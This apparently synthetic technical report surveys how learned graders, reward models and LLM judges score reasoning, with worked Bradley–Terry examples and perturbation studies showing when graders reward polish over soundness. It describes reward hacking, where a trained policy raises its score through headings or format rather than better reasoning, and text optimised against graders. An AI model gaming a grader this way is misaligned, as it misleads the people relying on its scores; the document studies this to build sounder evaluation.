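# Surface versus substantive judgement in learned graders and reward models

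## What learned graders are and how form differs from substance

A learned grader is a trained model that judges solutions to problems. It takes in a problem and one or more proposed solutions, usually as text, and outputs a score, a ranking or a written verdict. Most current graders use large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, but automated essay scorers, which examiners used long before chatbots existed, are also learned graders. AI developers use graders' scores to train new models and to pick one answer out of many. Researchers use them to rank rival systems, and some teachers use them to mark students' work.

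Besides its reasoning, a solution has surface features such as length, layout, tone and the use of words like "therefore". Good reasoning is often well laid out, so a grader could agree with human markers most of the time while responding mainly to the layout. Researchers study whether scores depend on the reasoning or on these surface features. The difference matters most when someone optimises against the score, because a model trained on scores that reward tidy headings will produce them whether or not its reasoning improves. Psychologists studied a related question in people decades earlier, when they compared how experts and novices sort physics problems.

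### Kinds of grader

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built an early grader for grade-school arithmetic. They had one language model write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution "correct" if its final answer matched the known one and "incorrect" otherwise. They then trained a second model on those labels to estimate the probability that a given solution to a problem is correct. A *reward model* is a learned grader whose score is used to train another model or to choose among its outputs. An *outcome reward model* is a reward model that gives a single score to a whole solution.

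This kind of grader reads the whole solution, but its training labels don't depend on the working. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (2024) represents a solution as a pair, an answer and a reasoning path, and the grader's builder can label the pair by the answer alone. Solutions that reach the right number through bad reasoning are then labelled as good in the training data, as Cobbe and colleagues themselves point out.

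A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step instead. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human labellers marked each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the PRM learned to predict the marks. To compare whole solutions, the step scores must be combined into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the steps' probabilities are treated as independent. Another option is to take the lowest step score. Multiplying makes the total depend partly on layout. Five steps at 0.95 each give about 0.77, while ten give about 0.60, so breaking the same working into more lines lowers the total unless the extra lines score close to 1.

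An *LLM judge* is a language model that has been trained or simply instructed to judge, and that gives its verdict in words. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes judges that compare two answers, judges that score a single answer, and judges that are given a reference solution. In the set-up described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives the question, a reference answer and the response, and returns YES or NO according to whether the response agrees with the reference, which is closer to matching than to checking. By contrast, the judge trained for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) has only the problem, the proof and a general rubric, so it must find the faults itself. It writes out the issues it has identified and then gives a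 score of 1, 0.5 or 0.

Many systems fall in between and use a marking scheme written for the particular problem. The grader in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) needs both a marking scheme and a reference proof, which is reasonable for a competition but unworkable for a new theorem, since nobody has written either. *QED-Nano* (2026), which presents a small proof-writing model, kept the marking scheme in its grader but dropped the reference proof because including it made the grades slightly worse.

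These grader types overlap. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, classify graders separately by architecture (whether they output a bare number or generated text) and by how much of the solution each score covers. An LLM judge can therefore act as an outcome grader. For instance, the mathematics prompt in *$V_1$* (2026) restricts the judge to the final answer and rules out credit for the quality of the method. A grader's training labels or instructions, rather than its type, show what it is supposed to judge.

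### What people do with the scores

In reinforcement learning, a model called the *policy* writes solutions, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring solutions more likely. Pan and colleagues write the policy's objective as the expected sum of rewards over the tokens (word fragments) of a solution. With an outcome reward model, every term but the last is zero, so the sum reduces to the expected score of the finished solution, and the algorithm gets no direct information about which steps were responsible for it. A process reward model (PRM) gives a reward at the end of each step. *Reward hacking* occurs when the policy's score rises without the improvement the score was meant to measure.

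*Best-of-N* does not change the policy. The policy generates N solutions, and the user keeps the one that the grader scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues mostly used N = 100. Because the user keeps only the top-scoring solution, one badly overrated solution among the hundred is enough to spoil the choice.

Benchmarks need graders wherever a program can't check the answer. MathArena, the evaluation platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), graded the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad with a jury of three LLM judges and a marking scheme for each problem. It took the lowest of their scores, and people then reviewed every solution. *Beyond Benchmarks* also argues that, for ranking models, freedom from bias matters more than accuracy on each item. Random errors blur the differences between models but don't change their expected order. A grader biased toward one model's style can rank the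 wrong model first, no matter how many problems it marks.

When marking student work, each score matters on its own, because errors that average out across a class still leave individual students with the wrong score. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes a course on economics and computing in which two copies of a language model grade each student's proof against a rubric and a sample solution, and a third copy picks the better grade. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compares LLM graders with two independent human graders on two real computer-science exams.

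### The ideal score

What should the number be? Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, define the ideal reward for a solution $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$r_*(x,y) = P(y \text{ is correct} \mid x).$$

They also give a step-by-step version, in which the first $k$ steps replace the whole solution. A trained grader estimates this quantity. Some reward models have a different target because they learn from people's choices between pairs of responses, and nothing guarantees that the two targets agree.

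A small arithmetic problem helps define both form and substance. A jacket costs 80 dollars, and a shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax to the reduced price. The reduced price is 60 dollars and the tax is 6 dollars, so the buyer pays 66 dollars.

The condition "given $x$" matters because a solution can't be scored without knowing the problem. Suppose a student subtracts the 10% tax from the 25% discount, takes the remaining 15% off the 80-dollar price and gets 68. This is wrong, but the same text would be right if the shop charged its tax on the original price.

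"Correct" is harder to define, because it can describe either the final answer or the reasoning. Another student writes: "25% minus 10% is 15%; 15% of 80 is 14; 80 minus 14 is 66." The student makes two mistakes (one is that 15% of 80 is 12, not 14), but they cancel and the final answer is right. The ideal score is 1 if "correct" means that the answer matches, as in the outcome-based definition of Xu and colleagues, and 0 if it means that the reasoning is sound. A proof often has no final number to match, so only the definition based on reasoning makes sense for proofs.

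That reading is awkward to formalise. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) observes that earlier work had no formal definition of a correct step, and offers two axioms: if every step is correct, the final answer is correct, and if any step is incorrect, the final answer is incorrect. Under the second axiom, because the student whose mistakes cancelled reached the correct answer of 66, every step must count as correct, including the false claim that 15% of 80 is 14. The definition may work well enough for steering a search towards right answers, but it fails as an account of good reasoning.

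In this report, *soundness* means that each step of the reasoning follows and that the steps together answer the question asked. An ideal grader of reasoning estimates the probability that the reasoning is sound.

### Four solutions to one problem

*Form* covers the features of a solution that can change while its reasoning stays the same, such as length, layout, connectives and tone. In practice, we can separate form from soundness by how an edit should affect an ideal grader's score. The score should stay the same after a *form-only change*, which leaves the reasoning intact, and fall after a *content change*, which makes the reasoning wrong or irrelevant.

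This way of testing comes from software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted it for language software, proposing "invariance" and "directional expectation" tests. These tests are useful because nobody needs to know the right score. Two markers who can't agree whether an essay deserves a 4 or a 5 can still agree that adding blank lines shouldn't change the score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM judges in a similar way, using some rewrites that reverse the correct verdict while keeping topic and structure, and others that change only spacing, wording or length.

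Here are four solutions to the jacket problem, two of them with the student's mistake about percentages.

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | 80 × 0.75 = 60. 60 × 1.10 = 66. Answer: 66. | We proceed carefully. Step 1: 80 × 0.75 = 60. Step 2: 60 × 1.10 = 66. Therefore, the buyer pays 66 dollars. |
| **Flawed** | 25% − 10% = 15%. 80 × 0.85 = 68. Answer: 68. | We proceed carefully. Step 1: 25% − 10% = 15%. Step 2: 80 × 0.85 = 68. Therefore, the buyer pays 68 dollars. |

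Now imagine two extreme graders, one whose score depends only on soundness and one whose score depends only on form.

| Comparison | Soundness-only grader prefers | Form-only grader prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound polished against flawed plain | Sound polished | Sound polished |
| Sound plain against flawed polished | Sound plain | Flawed polished |
| Sound against flawed, both plain or both polished | Sound | Neither |
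| Plain against polished, both sound or both flawed | Neither | Polished |

The comparison in the top row cannot be used to tell the graders apart. It is also probably the most common one in ordinary data, since careful people tend to be careful about both form and substance.

Real graders usually reward both soundness and polish. Suppose a grader adds $s$ points for soundness and $f$ points for polish. It then scores the sound plain solution $s - f$ points above the flawed polished one. If $s = 3$ and $f = 1$, it ranks the sound solution higher in every comparison with a flawed one, but still gives a point for "We proceed carefully". Success on the hardest pairing therefore shows that soundness outweighs form, but not whether form counts. Comparing two equally sound solutions that differ in polish measures $f$ directly. The two effects may also not be additive. A grader might catch the percentage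 mistake in the plain version and miss it in the polished one, which would show only if someone tested all four combinations of soundness and polish.

*RM-Bench* (2024), a test set for reward models, extends this design to chat, code, mathematics and safety questions. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a language model rewrites each detailed, formatted response in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and one short. Pairing the three versions of the correct response with the three versions of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons. *RM-Bench* calls a comparison "hard" when the wrong response has the fancier style, "normal" when the styles match and "easy" when the right response has the fancier style. It presents accuracy on easy comparisons as a measure of detecting substance when style cues are present, which is too generous because a grader that judged only form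 would get them all right. Every comparison sets a right response against a wrong one, so the benchmark never measures $f$ directly, and it has to be inferred from the gap between the easy and hard results.

### Where exposition and logic run together

The jacket example is a simple case because its polish adds no information. If the polished version had also said that the tax applies to the reduced price, the calculation would be the same, but a reader could see why the second step is right. This kind of clarity is part of a good solution, so a teacher would be right to give an extra mark for it.

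Omitted steps are harder to judge. A proof might contain the line "$f$ is continuous, so it has a maximum". If the function is defined on a closed interval such as [0, 1], the line is true and the writer has only omitted the citation of a standard theorem. On the open interval (0, 1), the same line can be false and the proof may fail. Even when the line is true, nobody can tell from the text whether the writer knew that the endpoints mattered.

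Rubrics used in practice tend not to separate form from substance. Shao and colleagues give 0.5 to proofs with sound overall logic but "minor errors or omitted details", so a slip in logic and a gap in exposition can get the same score. The labellers for Lightman and colleagues could accept a step only if its computations were easy to verify, and the *VersaPRM* (2025) labelling rules count a step as "bad" if it takes extensive effort to verify, even if it is true. A PRM that marks down a valid but terse step may therefore be reproducing its labels faithfully, so a fall in score after someone deletes an explanation is weak evidence of surface judgement. Score changes are better evidence when they follow edits that no sensible marker would reward or punish, such as changing the indentation or announcing that careful work is about to follow.

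However, it is hard to rephrase a response in another model's style without changing its quality, as Zheng and colleagues remark. The shortest style in *RM-Bench* has the same problem, because a shortened answer may have lost some of its reasons. MathArena instead tried to hold form constant. Before the olympiad proofs were graded, a language model rewrote them all to one set of formatting guidelines, and the team checked by hand that it followed the instructions reliably. This protects the ranking from differences in style but does not measure how much those differences would have affected it.

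### Two questions that people run together

Whether form moves the score and whether errors in reasoning lower it are separate questions, and a grader can do well on one and badly on the other. A grader that gives every solution 7 out of 10 is unaffected by form, but it is useless because errors don't affect its scores either. *JudgeSense* (2026) similarly measures stability separately from correctness. It tests whether a judge's verdict stays the same when its instructions are reworded, so a judge that is wrong on every item in the same way under both wordings gets full marks for stability. The mixed grader with $s = 3$ and $f = 1$ lowers the score heavily for errors, but form still influences it.

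Graders can also be insensitive to both form and substance in practice. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) found that the soundness scores language models gave to papers held steady whether the researchers damaged the papers' presentation or their soundness.

A grader can miss an error for reasons other than presentation. It may lack the mathematics to find the mistake, or it may check that the steps agree with one another but never compare them with the question. To establish that presentation is responsible, an experimenter has to show that the same error lowers the score less when the solution is better presented. The remedies also differ. Putting every solution into the same format can stop a grader from rewarding polish, but it doesn't help a grader that could not find the error.

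## Why training can teach a grader to reward form

Training pushes a grader to reproduce its labels, and more than one scoring rule can often do that. If the sound solutions in the data are usually also polished, a grader that scores by polish fits the labels about as well as one that scores by soundness.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Many reward models learn from pairs. Someone compares two responses to the same problem and picks the better one, and the grader learns to give the winner the higher score. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices. For responses $A$ and $B$ to a problem $x$ and a grader $r$,

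$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2.20 gives 90%. Training adjusts the grader to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because only differences matter, adding a constant to every score for a problem does not change the fit, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out.

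The model assumes that a single hidden score underlies all the choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways in which people violate this assumption. A marker might prefer A to B for its rigour, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity, and no single score can reproduce that cycle. Markers also differ, and pairwise choices can't show how. If the sound answer wins 60% of the time, the fitted score is the same whether each marker chooses it 60% of the time or 60% of markers judge by the reasoning and 40% by the look of the page.

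### A worked example

Take the four solutions to the jacket problem again, and suppose that

$$\text{score} = a \times \text{soundness} + b \times \text{polish},$$

where soundness and polish are each 1 or 0. Every training pair sets a sound, polished answer against a flawed, plain one, and the first wins 90% of the time. The best fit has

$$a + b = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 2.20.$$

The data contain no information about how to divide the 2.20 between $a$ and $b$.

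| Grader | $a$ | $b$ | Sound polished beats flawed plain | Sound plain beats flawed polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness only | 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Even split | 1.10 | 1.10 | 90% | 50% |
| Polish only | 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 10% |

With an even split, the grader is equally likely to prefer a sound, plain answer or a flawed, polished one. On new pairs like those in training, it is exactly as accurate as the soundness-only grader, so the usual check on held-out data would not reveal the difference.

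Which of these graders training produces depends partly on how strongly each feature registers. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that improves the fit. Soundness and polish always occur together here, so if both weights start at zero and the two features are equally strong signals, the weights receive identical nudges and end up equal. If polish instead registers as 3 rather than 1 inside the grader, its weight grows three times as fast and each unit of that weight counts three times as much. Polish then contributes 1.98 of the 2.20 and soundness only 0.22, so the sound, plain answer beats the flawed, polished one just 15% of the time.

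Polish is probably a stronger signal than correctness in many real graders. A grader can detect a heading from a few tokens, but it has to redo the calculation to find a mistake about percentages. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a Bradley–Terry label records which response won but not why, so a grader of mathematics may rely on how detailed a solution is.

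Now add pairs in which the two features conflict, and let the sound, plain answer beat the flawed, polished one 60% of the time. This gives a second equation:

$$a - b = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41.$$

Solving the two together gives $a \approx 1.30$ and $b \approx 0.90$. The data now determine both weights, but $b$ is still far from zero, so the grader would favour the polished answer 71% of the time when two answers are equally sound. The fit reflects the labels accurately. For $b$ to be zero, the sound answer would have to win the conflicting pairs as often as it wins the easy ones. That may not happen with human labels, because human markers also tend to favour form.

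A large dataset doesn't help much if few of its pairs conflict. With ten conflicting pairs, the standard error on $a - b$ is about 0.65, larger than the 0.41 being estimated, and adding a million easy pairs would not reduce it.

### Spurious correlation and underspecification

In the first version of the example, polish is a *spurious correlation* because it predicts the label but doesn't make the answer right. The data also leave the grader *underspecified*, meaning that models that fit the data equally well can disagree on new inputs. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) formalises this with the set of models whose error on the training distribution is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. In the example, with $\varepsilon = 0$, that set is the whole line $a + b = 2.20$.

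Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found that formatting distinguishes correct from incorrect solutions in every mathematics item of RewardBench, a popular test set for reward models. The correct solution puts its final answer in a box, while the incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. A grader that relied only on format would have scored almost zero, so this one was evidently using other information too, but its original score had overstated how well it judged mathematics.

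Eisenstein and colleagues tested for underspecification. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each, again varying only the seed. They did this for several tasks and model sizes. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on a summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue replies.

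This disagreement shows that the preference data left much of the scoring undetermined, but not that the models disagreed about polish. It also doesn't reveal mistakes that all the models share. In one example from Eisenstein and colleagues, every reward model in a group gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question.

Optimising against the score makes the problem worse because it changes the outputs the grader has to score. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the policy finding styles, lengths and formats that were rare in the preference data, where the grader has to extrapolate. Under the even split, a policy gains 1.10 points for repairing its reasoning and the same for adding headings, which is easier. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a mixture of a true part and a spurious part,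 and constructs a case in which optimising the reward lowers the rate of acceptable outputs even though it predicted acceptability in training. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports a similar result for agents that choose actions rather than write text. Rewards learned from partly mislabelled preferences were closer to the true reward on the training distribution than rewards learned from clean labels, but further from it in the situations that arose during reinforcement learning.

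### Implicit and explicit reward models

The data are not the only influence on how a grader fills the gap. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model that can share the same data, the same Bradley–Terry objective and the same starting language model. An *explicit* reward model takes the language model's internal representation of the problem and response, a vector $h_{x,y}$, and applies a learned linear function to it:

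$$r_{\text{EX}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle.$$

An *implicit* reward model has no such added part. It reads the reward off the probabilities that the language model $\pi$ assigns to the response, relative to a reference model that is normally its own starting point:

$$r_{\text{IM}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The analysis examines how one training step on a pair changes the score of another response. For an explicit reward model, the change is proportional to $\langle h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\rangle$, so a new response gains if its representation resembles the winner's more than the loser's. Its exact words matter only through that representation. For an implicit reward model, the change also depends on whether the new response shares tokens with the responses in the pair. Raising the probability of "yes" at one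 position takes probability from other words there, including "certainly", so a paraphrase of a winning response can lose reward.

A theorem shows the contrast under strong assumptions: the internal representations stay fixed during training, every training response is a single token, and both models can fit the training set perfectly. Each update then changes the output weights of only the two tokens in the training pair, so two tokens absent from training always tie, and the implicit model scores exactly 50% on such pairs. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least those pairs that the widest-margin linear separator of the training data ranks correctly, which may be all of them or very few.

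That guarantee depends on the quality of the representations. If they encode tone and length more clearly than validity, an explicit model can learn to reward tone and length. The theorem covers only dependence on particular words, which is one part of form.

In a controlled test, the researchers trained small models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four handwritten responses of each kind. Explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100% while the implicit ones fell to about 2%, far below chance, as the analysis of competing words would suggest. The researchers then trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary data, this time updating all the parameters.

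| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

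Explicit models did better than implicit models when the wording changed, but not when the subject changed. After training on chat, implicit models scored 83.0% on code, compared with 75.4% for explicit models, and 73.7% on RewardBench mathematics, compared with 51.3%. The two types tied on another mathematics set. Razin and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but they expect that other factors are involved.

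The largest gap in each direction comes from RewardBench mathematics, where Wu and colleagues found that the answer's format reveals which solution is correct. So neither gap is good evidence about which type of model follows the reasoning better. The paraphrase results don't have this problem. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept their meaning.

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This counts against the rival explanation that implicit models have the harder job because they must learn both. In a supporting experiment on finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, implicit models told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time but produced no valid routes. The researchers also tested a grader closer to an LLM judge, whose reward is the probability it gives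 to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. It handled changes of wording much as the explicit models did.

### Step labels made from sampled completions

The labels used to train process reward models concern the reasoning itself, but developers often generate them automatically because human step labels are expensive. A language model, the *completer*, takes the solution up to a given step and finishes it several times. If $K$ of $N$ completions reach the known answer, $K/N$ estimates the chance of success from that step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight completions and, in one version, labelled a step correct if any of them succeeded.

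In the jacket problem, suppose the step is "25% − 10% = 15%". A capable completer may notice after a line or two that the tax applies to the reduced price, start again and reach 66, so the bad step gets a good label. If the completer recovers in only one attempt out of ten, the chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. A sound step can also be marked wrong if the remaining problem is hard. If the completer finishes it one time in ten, all eight completions fail 43% of the time.

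The procedure is meant to measure whether a step is valid, which does not depend on the completer, but it instead measures how likely the completer is to reach the right answer. More completions would reduce the sampling noise, which *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats as a separate problem, but they would not remove this mismatch. Under the any-success rule, they would also make a bad step more likely to pass.

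Using a stronger completer doesn't solve the problem either. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the more capable of its completers tended to place the first error too late on problems it could usually solve, because it kept correcting the error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a common scheme in which every step before the first detected error counts as correct. If the real error is at step 3 and the procedure detects it at step 6, steps 3, 4 and 5 are wrongly labelled correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared sampled labels with human ones for seven completers. Accuracy was between 61% and 67% for all seven, and the largest completer was not the most accurate.

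These errors carry over into the graders. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of solutions in which experts had marked the first mistake. They scored each grader by F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on fully correct ones. A PRM trained on 860,000 solutions with sampled labels scored 40.1, while one trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples scored 56.5. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM trained on sampled labels did slightly better, with 65.9% correct answers compared with 64.9%.

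The reversal makes sense because best-of-8 checks only the final answer, and a right answer doesn't guarantee sound steps. In *ProcessBench*, experts examined solutions by open models of 2024 and found a flawed step in 3.5% of correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level set. Zhang and colleagues found that, on the hardest set, a PRM trained on an earlier collection of sampled labels located the error in 1.2% of the correct-answer solutions with a flawed step, compared with 28.2% for the same base model trained on human labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on automatically made labels again scored very low at locating errors.

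The comparisons above measure labels against correctness, not style, so they don't show whether such graders reward polish. In the Bradley–Terry example with conflicting pairs, flipping 10% of the labels at random shrinks both weights, $a$ from 1.30 to 0.92 and $b$ from 0.90 to 0.60. Labelling mistakes raise $b$ only if they favour polished solutions, for instance if completers recover more often from an error in a tidy solution than in a messy one.

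### The size of the effect

Theory doesn't determine how much a given grader rewards form. In the worked example, 90% accuracy is compatible with any $b$ from 0 to 2.20, and the value that training reaches depends on how strongly the grader registers each feature, which the equations don't specify. The theorem on implicit models gives an exact figure, but only for one-token responses. In the experiments with full-length responses, the explicit models' advantage under changed wording ranged from 3 percentage points on French translations to 47 on RewardBench mathematics. Measuring $b$ in one grader would not establish its value in another, since even reward models that differ only in their random seeds can rank new responses differently.

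## Experiments that alter one feature of a solution

The most direct way to measure what a grader rewards is to change one feature of a solution, leave the rest alone and score it again. For a solution $y$ and its edited version $y'$, the effect of the edit is

$$\Delta = r(x,y') - r(x,y).$$

An ideal grader has $\Delta = 0$ after a form-only change and a clearly negative $\Delta$ after a content change to a sound solution. Experimenters can also keep the solution and edit the question, since a right answer to one question may be wrong for another. Most disagreements about these experiments concern how an ideal grader would have scored the edited version.

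### Removing or changing the question

Xu and colleagues ran such tests on four open reward models: two PRMs from the Skywork-o1 family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and an outcome reward model and a PRM built on Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from five mathematics datasets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad questions. Three of their edits changed the question by deleting it, swapping it for another problem's question, or replacing its numbers with random ones. Three others cut the solution by removing the first half of the steps, the last half, or everything except the final answer.

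Of the edits to the question, deleting it changed the scores least and altering its numbers changed them most, especially on grade-school problems. The researchers also used most of the edited inputs for best-of-N selection, but not those with altered numbers. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over four of the datasets.

| Grader | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | Wrong question |
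|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama outcome model, N = 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama process model, N = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is consistent rather than whether its reasoning answers the question. The edits test this strong claim less well than they seem to.

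A solution usually reveals most of its question. Anyone who reads "80 × 0.75 = 60, 60 × 1.10 = 66" can guess that a price fell by 25% and then rose by 10%, and can check both multiplications without seeing the problem. A grader needs the question only to catch some mistakes, such as subtracting a 10% tax from a 25% discount. If most errors in a batch of 16 solutions are slips in calculation or algebra, even an ideal grader would lose little without the question. Xu and colleagues did not measure how well a human expert could choose without the question, so there is no human baseline for the 66.1.

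The loss was also small because selection had added little accuracy to begin with. Choosing among 16 solutions with the smaller Skywork model raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, and deleting the question removed 0.4 of them, about a fifth. The Llama outcome model, which chose among a much weaker policy's solutions, gained 10.4 points from selection and lost 3.0 of them, or 29%. With four candidates instead of 16, the smaller Skywork model lost half of its 1.8-point gain. Differences this small are also noisy. On one dataset of 500 problems, the same model did slightly better without the question (86.0% compared with 85.4%), a difference of three problems.

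Supplying the wrong question hurt selection more than supplying none, and with the two Llama graders, selection did slightly worse than no selection. Xu and colleagues count this as further evidence of reliance on consistency, but an ideal grader would behave in much the same way. Every candidate is a wrong answer to the substituted question, so all of them deserve a score near zero and the choice among them is arbitrary. A grader that ignored the question would have kept its full gain from selection. The smaller Skywork model came closest, keeping about half.

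It is also partly correct for a grader to react to altered numbers. If the question now prices the jacket at 120 dollars, a solution that starts from 80 is wrong and its score should fall sharply. The published plots show the size of each score change but not its direction, so they don't show how often the score fell when it should have. A grader could also react correctly for a shallow reason, by checking whether the question's numbers appear in the solution. Changing a number that the answer doesn't depend on, such as the jacket's size, would help test for this, because a grader that followed the reasoning would keep the score the same.

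Deleting the second half of a solution is even less informative. In this study, a PRM's score is the score of the last remaining step. After the deletion, that score is a prediction about unfinished work instead of an assessment of finished work, so it should change.

These graders can often judge a solution without the question, but they respond to the question when it contradicts the solution. The six edits do not test whether the graders can recognise bad reasoning, because none of the edits puts a mistake into the solution itself.

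### Rewording the steps and inserting errors

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, introduced mistakes into solutions. They had GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) edit solutions from *ProcessBench* in eight ways, and released the thousands of resulting pairs as PRM-BiasBench. Four types of edit keep the meaning. The other four are supposed to lower the score, and they include adding a false or unsupported assumption to a step. In one example, a sentence added to a step about remainders assumes without grounds that two numbers $a$ and $b$ are greater than 20.

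They then scored the original and edited versions from 0 to 1 with two PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model. The table gives the mean change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Make them terser | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
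| Reorder within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Delete the question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Change the question's numbers | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |

Style had almost no effect on either model's scores. The mean change was near zero, and the standard deviations were small, so the mean was not hiding large rises and falls that cancelled out.

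Tiwari and colleagues nevertheless call current PRMs "fluency detectors", which doesn't fit the table well. GPT-4o wrote the false assumptions in fluent English, so a grader that measured only fluency would have changed its scores by about zero, but Qwen's scores fell by 0.78 on average. If each score had either dropped by a full point or stayed the same, Qwen would have missed about one false assumption in five, which is a real weakness but a different one from measuring only fluency. The rewording tests can't show whether the label is right either, because every version they compare is fluent. Clumsy but sound solutions would be a better test. The researchers base the label mostly on later experiments, in which they optimised text against the scores. An earlier workshop version, also called *Reward Under Attack*, described PRMs as "generally robust to superficial edits", which fits these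 numbers better.

The paper's prose is also inconsistent with its table. According to the prose, Skywork reliably penalises unrelated questions, with changes peaking around −0.8, while Qwen mostly fails to. In the table, Skywork's mean drop is smaller than Qwen's, 0.20 against 0.32. The two descriptions of Skywork are hard to reconcile, because with a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most about 15% of the changes can be −0.8 or lower, whatever the shape of the distribution (by Cantelli's inequality). A figure caption likewise describes Qwen as missing the false assumptions, although Qwen has by far the larger drop. Claims about which flaws each model misses should therefore wait for a corrected version. The text and table are consistent on the style results.

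Some of the difference between the models comes from how the researchers combined step scores into one number. For Skywork, which estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, they used the last step's score. For Qwen, which looks for the first wrong step, they used the lowest step score. A false assumption that no later step uses doesn't change the final answer, so Skywork's last-step score may be correct to stay high, given what it estimates. With Qwen, the same assumption can reduce the overall score by lowering the score of just one step. The starting score also limits how far a score can fall, since a solution that starts at 0.5 can't lose 0.85.

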